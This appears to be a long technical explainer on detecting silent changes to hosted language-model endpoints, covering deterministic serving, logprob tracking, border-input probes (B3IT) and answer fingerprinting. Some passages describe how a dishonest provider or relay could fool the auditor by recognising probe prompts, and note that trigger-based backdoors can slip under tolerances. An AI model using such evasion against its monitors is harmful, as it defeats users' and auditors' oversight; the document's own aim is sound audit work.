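Llama's results are perfect, but Gemma's are poor. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so its failures don't contradict the documentation, but a verifier can't assume that a setting called "deterministic" works for every model. The attention kernel also matters. With a different kernel, SGLang's deterministic mode produced matching results for generating and reading in only 3 of 384 comparisons on Llama. Qin and colleagues' engine, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof that its logits are repeatable and passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

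### When a service becomes more or less repeatable

A provider can change how much a model's log-probabilities vary without changing its weights, and either an increase or a decrease in variation can invalidate a baseline. A baseline that requires exact matches fails when variation appears, for example because a lightly used endpoint becomes popular and its batches start to vary in size.

A statistical baseline can fail when the variation disappears. Suppose a verifier took 100 readings from a noisy endpoint, with an average of −0.6931 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The uncertainty in that average is about 0.002. The provider then switches to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in a new order, and every reading becomes −0.6880. Each reading is still within the old normal range, but the average has moved by 0.0051, about two and a half times the uncertainty, so a test with a 5% false-alarm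 rate would report a change. If the verifier dismissed the alarm and kept the old tolerance, the check would still miss shifts of 0.01 or 0.02 that it could now detect with one query.

Deterministic serving makes exact checks possible again, but only while the configuration stays the same. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, kernel version, number format and the number of GPUs that share the model from their guarantee, and Thinking Machines Lab likewise notes that a different GPU or software version may give different values. If a software upgrade shifted a log-probability by 0.001, a deterministic endpoint would fail the next exact check, while the same shift would be hard to notice on a noisy endpoint.

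A provider that serves one model on several kinds of hardware, as Anthropic does with Claude, could make every machine deterministic and still return different values for the same prompt. A verifier could store all of these values and accept any of them, but only if it had reached every kind of machine during enrolment. A new kind of hardware added later would return a value missing from the baseline.

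## How can noisy log-probabilities still serve as a baseline?

Exact-match checks fail on real services because log-probabilities vary between repeated readings. Chauvin and colleagues treat each log-probability as a noisy measurement and compare the averages of repeated readings, a method they call logprob tracking. The verifier needs enough readings for the noise to average out, but doesn't need to know what causes it.

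### From repeated readings to a verdict

The verifier sends the single letter "x" and asks for one output token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. It repeats the request *N* times to record the baseline and *N* times at a later check. In most of Chauvin and colleagues' experiments, *N* was 10.

An endpoint that returns 20 log-probabilities may include a rare token in one reading and omit it from the next because it has slipped to 21st place. The method then gives the missing token the lowest log-probability in the list that omits it. The true value can't be higher than this, so the substitution tends to understate how far the token has fallen. If the provider cut its lists from 20 tokens to five, the other 15 tokens would all receive the fifth token's value, which is too high for them, and an unchanged endpoint would appear to have changed. To avoid this, the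 verifier would have to shorten the stored lists as well.

Next, the verifier averages each token's log-probability on each side and computes

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where *m* is the number of different tokens seen on either side, and the two terms inside the bars are token *i*'s averages before and after. *S* is therefore the average distance that the tokens have moved. In the earlier example with three colours, a provider's alteration raised the logit for "red" from 1 to 1.9. Without noise, the averages would be:

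| Token | Before | After | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | −0.408 | −0.713 | 0.305 |
| red | −1.408 | −0.813 | 0.595 |
| green | −2.408 | −2.713 | 0.305 |

The mean of the last column gives an *S* of 0.402.

Noise makes *S* greater than zero even when the model hasn't changed. If single readings have a standard deviation of 0.05, two sets of ten from an unchanged model will typically give an *S* of about 0.018. A permutation test shows whether the observed *S* is larger than chance would produce. The verifier pools all 2*N* readings, splits them at random into two groups of *N*, computes *S* for these groups, and repeats this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so the observed *S* should be similar to the values from the shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an *S* at least as large as the observed one.

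This test makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, which is useful when an endpoint's readings switch between several typical values. It requires the baseline to contain every individual reading, since a verifier can't reshuffle averages. The test also needs enough readings to produce a low p-value. With three readings per side, there are only 20 ways to split the six into two equal groups, and two of them reproduce the original grouping, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. Four readings per side lower the minimum to about 0.03, and ten per side allow 184,756 splits.

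### How many readings it takes

The number of readings needed depends on the size of the noise and the size of the shift. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the standard approximation for comparing two averages:

$$N \approx \frac{2(z_1+z_2)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single reading and δ is the shift the verifier wants to detect. The two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, as before.

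Suppose the noise and the shift are both 0.05. The rule gives 15.7, so the verifier needs about 16 readings per side. This approximation is slightly too low for small samples, as *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* points out, and an exact calculation gives 17. A shift of 0.005, ten times smaller, takes a hundred times as many readings, or about 1,570 per side. That is still far fewer than the 630,000 sampled answers per side in the earlier example of two tied tokens. If the noise were 0.02, about 250 readings per side would be enough to detect the same 0.005 shift.

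The rule describes a single token, while *S* combines 20 or more. The extra tokens add evidence, but less than the same number of independent tokens would, because softmax makes their log-probabilities depend on one another.

The rule also assumes that the readings are independent. Readings taken within the same minute may be correlated, because the server load is similar and perhaps the same machine handles them. If every pair of readings in a session had a correlation of 0.1, then *N* readings would be equivalent to only *N*/(1 + 0.1(*N* − 1)) independent ones. For 1,570 readings that is about ten, and taking more in the same session would hardly help.

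The permutation test has the same weakness. It treats all readings as interchangeable, so a baseline recorded at night could differ significantly from a check at noon even if the model hasn't changed. Verifiers should spread their readings over time. In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues take one reading an hour and compare each set of 24 with the previous 24, so both sets include busy and quiet hours.

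### The TinyChange benchmark

The altered models in the earlier comparison of prompts come from TinyChange, a benchmark that Chauvin and colleagues built to measure how small a change a method can detect. It has 58 versions of each of five models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some versions were fine-tuned, either fully or with LoRA, for between 1 and 512 steps with one training example per step. The examples came from real conversations with GPT-4, which resemble what these models already write, so the fine-tuning should be hard to detect. Other versions had between about a thousandth and all of their weights removed, or had random noise added to every weight.

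The researchers mixed their test prompts with three times as many random user prompts in each batch to imitate a shared server. They ran 1,000 tests of each altered version against its original, and 1,000 of each original against itself, with ten readings per side. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that a test on an altered model gives a larger statistic than a test on an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

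The researchers compared logprob tracking with two methods that need only the model's text output. One gives the model 100 abstract algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and compares how often it answers each question correctly before and after a possible change.

The other is model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues used to audit Llama endpoints. The auditor takes 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asks the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. From this the auditor computes the maximum mean discrepancy:

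$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k}_{\text{old, old}} + \overline{k}_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{old, new}}$$

The terms are the average similarities between pairs of old answers, between pairs of new answers, and between old and new answers. If the model hasn't changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero.

The choice of similarity measure determines which changes the test can detect. An auditor who scored only correctness would miss a change in wording that left accuracy the same. A test that counts two answers as similar only if they are identical would detect any change given enough samples, but long sampled answers are rarely identical, so a small sample might contain no matches. Counting the positions at which two answers match works better with few samples. Gao and colleagues found that this measure detected fine-tuning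 on computer code more than half the time after 42 training steps, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much weaker at distinguishing a model in FP16 from the same model in FP32.

### What the comparison found

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Input tokens per test | Output tokens per test | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 | 20 | $0.14 |
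| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 | 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 | 20,000 | $146 |

Logprob tracking clearly costs less, but its lead over the algebra questions in accuracy is less certain because their intervals overlap widely. The averages also depend on the mix of alterations, which ranges from a single fine-tuning step to the deletion of every weight. The smallest change that each method detects well is more informative. When weights were deleted, model equality testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only with half of them missing, and the algebra questions with a sixteenth missing. Logprob tracking reached it with about a thousandth missing, the smallest fraction tested. It could also detect a single step of full fine-tuning on one conversation.

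One request an hour costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Each request adds one reading to the record, so collecting the ten readings for a new test takes ten hours. Collecting ten readings every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year. The costs of the other methods also assume that the verifier sends each prompt once an hour, so the comparison is fair.

Model equality testing did poorly partly because of its settings, which Gao and colleagues chose for auditing the answers that users sample. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) tried many settings for each method in a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, which covered nine models and a wider range of alterations. At temperature 0, model equality testing reached an AUC of 0.88 for $67 a year. Random sampling at temperature 1 had been hiding many of the small changes. Text-only methods have improved in other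 ways too. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, 2026) reports more detection power than earlier methods when the auditor can make only a few queries. The follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues also introduces a cheap method based on prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied.

A dishonest provider could defeat logprob tracking by recognising the one-letter prompt and returning stored log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation if anyone discovered it. Varied, longer prompts would make the deception harder, and the method works at least as well with them, though they would cost somewhat more.

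### Why small LoRA updates are harder to detect

Logprob tracking had no clear lead on models with LoRA fine-tuning, which were difficult for all three methods. The likely reason is that LoRA changes the weights less, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to its restricted form. Any matrix of weight changes is a sum of simple components, whose strengths are called singular values. The matrix's overall size is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. LoRA of rank 8 can produce at most eight components per matrix. Even if these matched the eight strongest components of a full update, the LoRA update would be smaller because it would lack the rest.

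This can account for only part of the difference. In the small Qwen model the researchers tested, the matrices that LoRA altered are at most 896 wide. Keeping eight of 896 equally strong components would make an update about ten times smaller, but the measured difference after one step was a factor of about 3,000. Some of the rest probably arises because the researchers applied LoRA only to the attention layers, whereas full fine-tuning changed the whole model. LoRA also normally starts with one of its two matrices at zero, which probably contributes because their product then grows slowly at first. The difference did shrink with training, to a factor of about 1,400 after 16 steps and 250 after 256.

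The size of a weight change only roughly predicts its effect on the model's answers. For example, a provider could use LoRA to teach a model a narrow but important new behaviour while barely changing the log-probabilities after "x".

### Why a harmless update still breaks the baseline

Averaging makes a baseline robust to noise but not to updates. Logprob tracking is designed to detect even a single fine-tuning step on one ordinary conversation, which is about as harmless as an update can be. After such an update, checks against the old baseline would keep detecting the same difference, and the verifier could easily overlook a second, more serious change. The verifier would need a new baseline to keep monitoring the endpoint.

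Chauvin and colleagues defend this sensitivity because any systematic change can affect whether research is reproducible. In his own article, Chauvin accepts small changes but wants providers to disclose them so that users can check whether their applications still work. Such sensitivity suits a researcher who needs the same system for every run of an experiment. A software developer is more likely to find that most alarms lead to hours of testing and no visible problem.

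It would help if the size of the shift showed whether the change mattered. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested a related idea on successive versions of open-weight models. They looked for questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong, which occur even when a model improves overall. For example, Qwen3 8B scored about four points higher on average than its predecessor, but it chose the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, while the older model had correctly chosen the blue whale.

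One signal was how much more likely the new version's answer was under the new model than under the old one. For some updates it was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.51 for detecting Llama 3.1's new errors on grade-school mathematics. Its best AUC was 0.80, for one Qwen update on a coding test, but no update produced more than 17 new errors on that test. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates.

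Sheng and Lu compared questions within each update, so their results don't rule out that larger updates do more damage overall. But if a probability shift on the question itself predicts so poorly whether the answer got worse, a shift on the letter "x" is unlikely to predict it well.

### Setting a minimum effect size

A verifier can avoid some unnecessary alarms by ignoring shifts below a chosen size. Chauvin and colleagues do this in their live monitoring, which runs hourly on many endpoints and has no independent record of when models changed. An alarm requires *S* to exceed 1.0 and to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means that token probabilities have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. In the colour example, "red" went from 24.5% to 44% and *S* was only 0.40, so the monitor would have ignored the change. The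 37 suspected changes it reported must therefore all have been large. It would almost certainly miss the single fine-tuning steps that the same method detected in the benchmark.

Statistics can't determine where the cut-off should be. Hickey and colleagues make this point about clinical trials, where doctors have to decide how large a fall in blood pressure would matter to a patient. Verifiers have less evidence to guide their choice, because there is no established link between an *S* of 0.1 on a one-letter prompt and, for example, the quality of a translation.

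Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, set the tolerance on behaviour instead. The auditor gives the same prompts to the old and new versions, and a program scores every answer from 0 to 1 for a quality such as toxicity. The test works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on being able to tell old scores from new ones. Each prompt multiplies the gambler's money by

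$$\frac{1+\varphi(b)-\varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

where *b* and *b′* are the old and new scores, φ is a small neural network trained on earlier scores to separate the two versions, and ε is the tolerance. Dividing by *e* to the power ε acts as a fee on every bet, so the gambler can expect to make money only if the versions differ by more than the tolerance. The auditor reports a change if the money reaches 20 units. If the difference is within the tolerance, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however often the auditor looks. This avoids the steady stream of false alarms that comes from repeating an ordinary test every hour.

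Richter and colleagues chose tolerances by measuring changes that a user might accept anyway. For toxicity, their lowest tolerance was 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings. At low tolerances, the test detected all five versions they had fine-tuned on other tasks. It detected a version less often as they raised the tolerance towards that version's true distance from the original. For translation, they used 0.0072, the distance produced by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. Such tolerances are easier to justify than a cut-off for *S*, but the method needs hundreds of prompts and a reliable way to score the behaviour.

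When a monitor with a minimum effect size raises no alarm, the verifier can't conclude that any change was small, because there may have been too few readings to detect a larger one. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes a stricter approach for comparing training methods. The researcher fixes a margin in advance and certifies two methods as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside it. In one earlier experiment, two methods had scored within 0.006 of each other, and the margin was 0.01. With two training runs per method, the chance of certifying them was only about 3%. Raising it to 80% would take 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

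The same approach works for the average log-probability of a token. With noise of 0.05 and a margin of 0.05, about 18 independent readings per side give an 80% chance of certifying a model that hasn't changed. If the log-probability has moved by 0.025, half the margin, the verifier needs about 50 per side for the same chance. The permutation test doesn't work here, because shuffling old and new readings together makes sense only when testing the hypothesis that there is no difference.

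Any tolerance lets some harmful changes through. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, may leave ordinary answers almost unchanged. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed to find such isolated changes, and raising the cut-off for *S* makes them harder to find with logprob tracking too. An auditor certifying a model as safe would therefore want a much lower tolerance than a developer who cares about the layout of its answers.

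Small updates can also add up. Suppose that each update moves every log-probability by 0.2 in the same direction as the one before, and that an alarm requires *S* to exceed 1.0. If the updates come several days apart, a monitor that compares each day with the previous day will never raise an alarm, but a monitor that keeps its original baseline will raise one after the sixth update.

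## Why must some text-only probes be found again after a change?

Logprob tracking works only where a provider returns log-probabilities, and most providers don't. Without them, a verifier has to detect small logit shifts from text alone. At temperature 1, detecting a rise of 0.01 in one logit took about 630,000 sampled answers per side in the earlier example of two tied tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, the 2026 follow-up by Chauvin and colleagues, reduces this number with a method called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). B3IT lowers the temperature almost to zero and uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the model's first choice. An update tends to break these ties, so the verifier then needs new prompts as well as new records.

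### Why a low temperature helps only at a tie

Softmax divides every logit by the temperature, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 has the same effect as multiplying every gap between logits by 100. If two tokens tie and an update raises one of their logits by 0.01, the split at temperature 0.01 moves from 50/50 to 73/27, as it would with a rise of 1 at temperature 1. By the earlier formula, a verifier needs about 66 answers per side to detect this shift. A rise of 0.02 moves the split to 88/12, which takes about 19 answers per side to detect.

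If one token's logit already leads by 1, sampling at temperature 0.01 multiplies that lead by 100. The second token's probability is then about e⁻¹⁰⁰, so in practice it never appears, and a shift of 0.02 in the logits makes no visible difference.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define a signal-to-noise ratio that compares how far a small change in the weights moves the token probabilities with how much a single sampled answer varies by chance. In terms of logits, its square is

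$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\; d^{\top}\left(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\right)d$$

where *d* lists the change in each token's logit and *p* lists the token probabilities at temperature *T*. The expression after the fraction is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If one token leads, it takes nearly all the probability as *T* falls, and this variance shrinks much faster than *T*² does. If two tokens tie, each keeps half the probability, so the variance settles at a fixed value while *T*² goes on shrinking. Therefore

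$$\lim_{T\to 0}\text{SNR} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if one token leads} \\ \infty & \text{if two or more tokens tie} \end{cases}$$

The second case holds for almost every possible change to the weights. The exceptions are changes that move all the tied logits by the same amount. Chauvin and colleagues call this split a phase transition.

With only two tokens in play, a change of 0.02 in the gap between them gives these ratios:

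| Temperature | Two tokens tie | One token leads by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻²² |

The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio. The choice of prompt hardly matters at temperature 1, but at 0.01 it determines whether the verifier can detect the change.

### Finding border inputs

Two logits would almost never be equal if they could take any value. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they observe to rounding, which gives nearby logits the same stored value, and to variation in arithmetic between requests. At a temperature of exactly 0, ties can be observed only if the arithmetic varies, because a perfectly repeatable server would break a tie the same way every time.

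To find border inputs, the verifier tries a long list of very short prompts, most of them a single token. It sends each prompt three times, asks for one token of output, and keeps the prompt if the answers differ. Sending each prompt only twice would miss more border inputs, because a prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same answer twice half the time, but three times only a quarter of the time. If one prompt in 100 is a border input, either approach takes about 400 requests for each one found. Three has a slight advantage because the verifier can stop as soon as an answer differs. A fourth request would reduce the number of requests per border input found only if more than three quarters of all prompts were border inputs.

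Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 prompts on each of nine open-weight models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model, or roughly 0.5% to 6%. They also tried 1,000 prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints and found at least five border inputs on 86 of them. Their counts for individual endpoints suggest that 1,500 requests would have been enough to find five on most endpoints. The verifier then sends each border input another 50 times to record which tokens appear and how often. In the live trial, this whole initial stage cost less than half a US cent per endpoint.

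### Testing whether the answers have changed

In its simplest form, a check sends each border input again a few times and raises an alarm if the set of tokens differs from the recorded set. Suppose *k* tokens tie with equal probability, and the verifier took *n*₁ answers at enrolment and *n*₂ at the check. If nothing has changed, then

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le k\left(q^{n_1}+q^{n_2}\right), \qquad q=\frac{k-1}{k}$$

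where *q* is the chance that a single answer misses any particular one of the tied tokens.

If the model has changed so that only one of the *k* tokens still appears, the chance of missing the change is at most *k* to the power −*n*₁, which is practically zero with two tokens and 50 enrolled answers. False alarms are harder to avoid. Three new answers from an unchanged border input will all agree 25% of the time, so a monitor that sent five such prompts three times each and reacted to any missing token would raise a false alarm in 76% of its checks. Ten new answers per prompt would reduce this to about 1%.

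Chauvin and colleagues also prove that for two tied tokens, with *n* answers on each side, no test can bring the sum of the two error rates below 2 to the power −(*n* + 1). The error bounds for their own test add up to ten times this limit. Each extra answer per side halves those bounds, so four extra answers per side are enough to make up the tenfold difference.

Their experiments use a graded measure, which makes three answers per prompt workable. For each prompt, they compute the total variation distance between the old and new token shares, which is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if no token appears in both, and average it over five prompts. For evenly tied prompts and three new answers per prompt, the average is about 0.25 when nothing has changed and 0.5 when every prompt has settled on one of its two tokens. Spreading requests over several prompts also helps. Ten answers to each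 of five prompts detected changes better than 50 answers to one.

On a wider version of the TinyChange benchmark, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks, using five prompts with three answers each. At the same price, the next-best text-only method, model equality testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61. The $67-a-year version of that test comes close to B3IT's accuracy but costs about 30 times as much. B3IT costs about 16 times as much as logprob tracking because it sends 15 requests an hour instead of one. Its AUC was 0.87 even when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

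### The trial on commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then tried the method on the 93 commercial endpoints, serving 64 models, that Chauvin describes in his article. At temperature 0, they found a border input within 1,000 prompts for 62% of the endpoints. Slightly higher temperatures raised this to about 80%, but the extra border inputs were less sensitive, because sampling can produce a second token even when the two tokens are not quite tied.

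A longer search at temperature 0 found the required five on 54 endpoints. Success depended on the host as well as the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers found dozens of border inputs through Anthropic's own endpoint but none in nearly 15,000 requests through Amazon Bedrock. They don't explain the difference, but Bedrock's arithmetic may vary less between requests, or the two services may treat a temperature of 0 differently.

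They checked the 54 endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the changes: on 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who missed the announcement would have kept requesting the old name and receiving the new model's answers. Two changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, came around the time that Together redirected the same model to a newer version, so those hosts may have made a similar swap. No outside source confirms the other five changes.

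Eight is probably an undercount of the endpoints that changed, because the condition for counting a change was strict. If five evenly tied prompts each settled on one of their usual tokens, the average distance would be exactly 0.5, and a smaller update that broke only two or three of the ties would normally stay below the threshold. Changes that lasted less than four days did not count either.

### Reasoning models

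On 18 of the 93 endpoints, the search found no border inputs at any temperature because every request returned an empty answer. Two of these endpoints seemed to need at least two tokens of output. The other 16 ran reasoning models whose reasoning the researchers could not switch off, and that reasoning used up the single requested token before the visible answer began.

In the survey of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues worked around this by turning reasoning off where the service allowed it. Elsewhere they gave the model a reasoning budget, in several cases 256 tokens, and waited for the first visible token, which makes each answer hundreds of times longer. With this approach, some Qwen3 endpoints yielded one border input and others none, even after about 6,000 requests. Reasoning also weakens the logic of the method, because two requests can follow different chains of thought and end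 in different answers without a tie at the final step.

This excludes some of the newest closed models. On GPT-6 Astra, for example, a verifier cannot turn off reasoning or lower the temperature, and cannot use logprob tracking instead.

### What an update does to the probe

A border input is sensitive only while the tie lasts. Suppose an update opens a gap of 0.1 between two tokens that used to tie, and a later one moves the gap by another 0.02 in either direction. At temperature 0.01 the softmax formula gives:

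| State of the model | Gap | How often the second token appears |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 0 | 1 answer in 2 |
| After the first update | 0.10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| After a second update that narrows the gap | 0.08 | 1 in 3,000 |
| After a second update that widens the gap | 0.12 | 1 in 163,000 |

The first update is obvious within a few answers. The second would have been just as easy to detect if the tokens had still been tied, since the verifier needs only about 19 answers per side to detect a shift of 0.02. Once the tokens are no longer tied, the verifier would almost certainly see the same token in all 50 answers before the second update and all 50 after it. Distinguishing a rate of one in 22,000 answers from a rate of one in 3,000 takes tens of thousands of answers per side.

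Recording the prompt's new answers as a baseline would therefore achieve very little, because later checks would still match that baseline after further small updates. The verifier has to search the updated model for a replacement prompt. These figures are calculated from the theory, not measured. Leshin and colleagues say more cautiously that B3IT's probes may need to be found again after a change, because the model's decision boundaries may have moved.

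Rounding can make the loss even more abrupt. If the tied logits move apart by a single BF16 step of 0.125, the second token appears in only about one answer in 270,000.

An update can also break unused ties, so finding extra border inputs in advance doesn't solve the problem. No one has directly measured how many survive, but Chauvin and colleagues tested whether border inputs carry over between hosts of the same model. The odds that a prompt was a border input on one host were 2.4 times higher if it was one on another. For hosts of different models, the factor was 1.07, which is almost no relationship. If 1% of prompts are border inputs, the same-model factor raises the chance to only about 2.4%, so a reserve of 60 would supply one or two on another host. An update that changes the weights only slightly might leave more of them intact.

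A change in the serving stack can have the same effect even if the weights stay the same. At temperature 0, a border input's answers vary because of variation in the arithmetic. If a provider switched to batch-invariant kernels, all the border inputs could stop varying at the same time, and a new search at temperature 0 might find no replacements. The verifier would have to raise the temperature slightly so that sampling chose randomly between the tied tokens.

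Old border inputs are still worth keeping to detect a rollback. If a provider withdraws an update and restores the earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, the old ties should return and the prompts should produce both tokens again. New border inputs found on the withdrawn version would show only that something had changed.

This approach grew out of a problem for which a probe only had to work once. In *TamperNN* (2019), Le Merrer and Trédan, who both later worked on B3IT, looked for ways to detect tampering with image classifiers. They searched for markers, which are images likely to change class if anyone alters the model, and defined the decision boundary as the set of inputs for which two classes tie for the highest probability. If each marker has a 50% chance of reacting to a given alteration, seven are enough to detect it with 99% confidence. If the chance is 1%, it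 takes about 460. The owner of a classifier knows what its answers should be, and so can treat any difference as an attack and restore the original model, after which the markers work again. Someone who monitors a hosted model has to accept the altered version as the new baseline and keep monitoring it.

### Fixed prompts keep their sensitivity but need more requests

Prompts sampled at ordinary temperatures lose sensitivity much more slowly. With the same two tied tokens at temperature 1, an update that opens a gap of 0.1 moves the split from 50/50 to 52.5/47.5, and the prompt remains almost exactly as sensitive to the next change. The gap would have to reach 10 to make the prompt as uninformative as the border input became. So after an update, the verifier can keep the prompt and replace only the recorded answers. But the prompt has poor sensitivity from the start, so the verifier must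 send more requests or settle for detecting larger changes.

| Method | Requests per check | What to replace after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 10 | Recorded readings |
| B3IT | 15 | Prompts and recorded answers |
| Model equality testing | 250 | Recorded answers |
| Five choice prompts of Miao and colleagues | 250 | Recorded answers |
| Stability Monitor | 800 | Recorded answers |

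Logprob tracking combines cheap checks with a permanent prompt. The log-probabilities after the letter "x" respond to the next update whether or not any tokens are tied, so no new search is needed. Endpoints that return only text require either cheap checks with a new search after every change or more expensive checks with permanent prompts. B3IT, which takes the first approach, is much cheaper than Stability Monitor, which takes the second. A new B3IT search of 1,500 requests and 250 recorded answers amounts to little more than two Stability Monitor fingerprints.

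The gap in monitoring is a harder problem to avoid. The verifier has no sensitive probe until it finds new ones and records the model's answers to them. If the provider updates the model again during that time, the second change could become part of the new baseline unnoticed. Fixed prompts leave a shorter gap because the answers that revealed the first change can begin the new record.

Frequent changes make this worse. In *KBF*, a method for auditing relays, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) left B3IT, logprob tracking and Stability Monitor out of their comparison because all three compare an endpoint with its own past behavior. A relay may switch suppliers so often that it has no stable past. This affects B3IT most, because it loses its prompts as well as its record at each switch. An auditor also couldn't easily find border inputs on the developer's own service and use them to test the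 relay, because few carry over from one host to another.

One advantage of new prompts over permanent ones is that they are harder for a dishonest relay to recognise. Miao and colleagues warn that such a relay could identify an auditor's probes and send only those to the genuine model, which is easy if the probes come from a fixed public list. Fang and colleagues therefore generate fresh questions for each model they audit, and can do so again for each new version. Their selection rule is nearly the reverse of B3IT's. They also put each candidate question to the model three times, but they keep it only if the answers agree, because they want probes that still work after minor changes in how a provider serves the model.

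## Can a coarser fingerprint outlast an update?

A probe that still works after a minor change can't show that the change took place. Similarly, a check with a high threshold τ helps a baseline stay usable after small updates but can't rule them out. Logprob tracking is sensitive enough that Chauvin and colleagues could use it to detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it needs a new baseline after almost every update.

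### One-word answers from 165 models

Bruckner's July 2026 survey shows where a threshold can be set. He gave his ten one-word tasks, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, to 165 models on OpenRouter. Most models answered each of the 40 combinations 30 times at temperature 1, and the most expensive ones answered 15 times. The survey cost $34.44. Models tended to repeat their answers. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

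Bruckner's distance measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is based on entropy, which is 0 bits if a model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it divides its answers evenly between two:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(P)-\tfrac12H(Q),\qquad H(P)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

*P* and *Q* are the two distributions of answers, and the first term is the entropy of an equal mixture of them. Mixing two identical distributions adds no entropy, so the divergence is 0. If one model always answers "heads" and the other always answers "tails", each distribution has an entropy of 0 but the mixture has an entropy of 1, so the divergence is 1.

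In the earlier example with three colours, a change raised the share of "red" from 24.5% to 44%, but the divergence between the old and new distributions is only 0.032. With 15 answers on each side, chance alone would produce an average divergence of roughly 0.05 on this question. If all 40 combinations shifted by this much, the average distance would rise from about 0.05 to about 0.08.

Bruckner's threshold has to be much higher than that. He compared two halves of the same model's answers (genuine pairs), the same model at different providers, and halves from different models (impostor pairs). The median distances were 0.140, 0.227 and 0.463. The table shows what share of each group a verifier would accept as τ moves:

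| Threshold τ | Same deployment | Same model, another provider | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.140 | 50% | under 50% | under 5% |
| 0.227 | over 50% | 50% | under 5% |
| Equal error rate (above 0.308) | 92.7% | at least 71% | 7.3% |
| 0.463 | over 92.7% | at least 71% | 50% |

At the 7.3% equal error rate, the threshold accepts 7.3% of the different-model pairs. Bruckner places 0.308 among the closest 5% of those pairs, so the threshold must be above 0.308. A check at that threshold would easily accept the altered colour model.

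The threshold is so high partly because a single value of τ has to serve every model, and some models' answers vary randomly much more than others'. A model that always answers 42, for example, has no random variation on that question. A verifier who recorded one model several times could lower its threshold and detect smaller changes, but the baseline would then expire sooner.

### Changes that pass and changes that fail

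OpenRouter sends requests for some models to several providers, so Bruckner could test how well a fingerprint works when the serving stack changes. He compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same model. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. This means that a randomly chosen impostor looked closer to the enrolled model than a genuine endpoint did about 12% of the time, up from 3%.

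Ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. A typical pair of different models is 0.463 apart, so Bruckner overstates the result in describing all ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do. OpenAI's GPT-4 and the version on Microsoft's Azure, for example, were 0.392 apart. The furthest pair, two copies of Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and Parasail, did exceed the typical distance, at 0.716. Quantisation, different versions of the weights or something else in the serving stack could explain such gaps.

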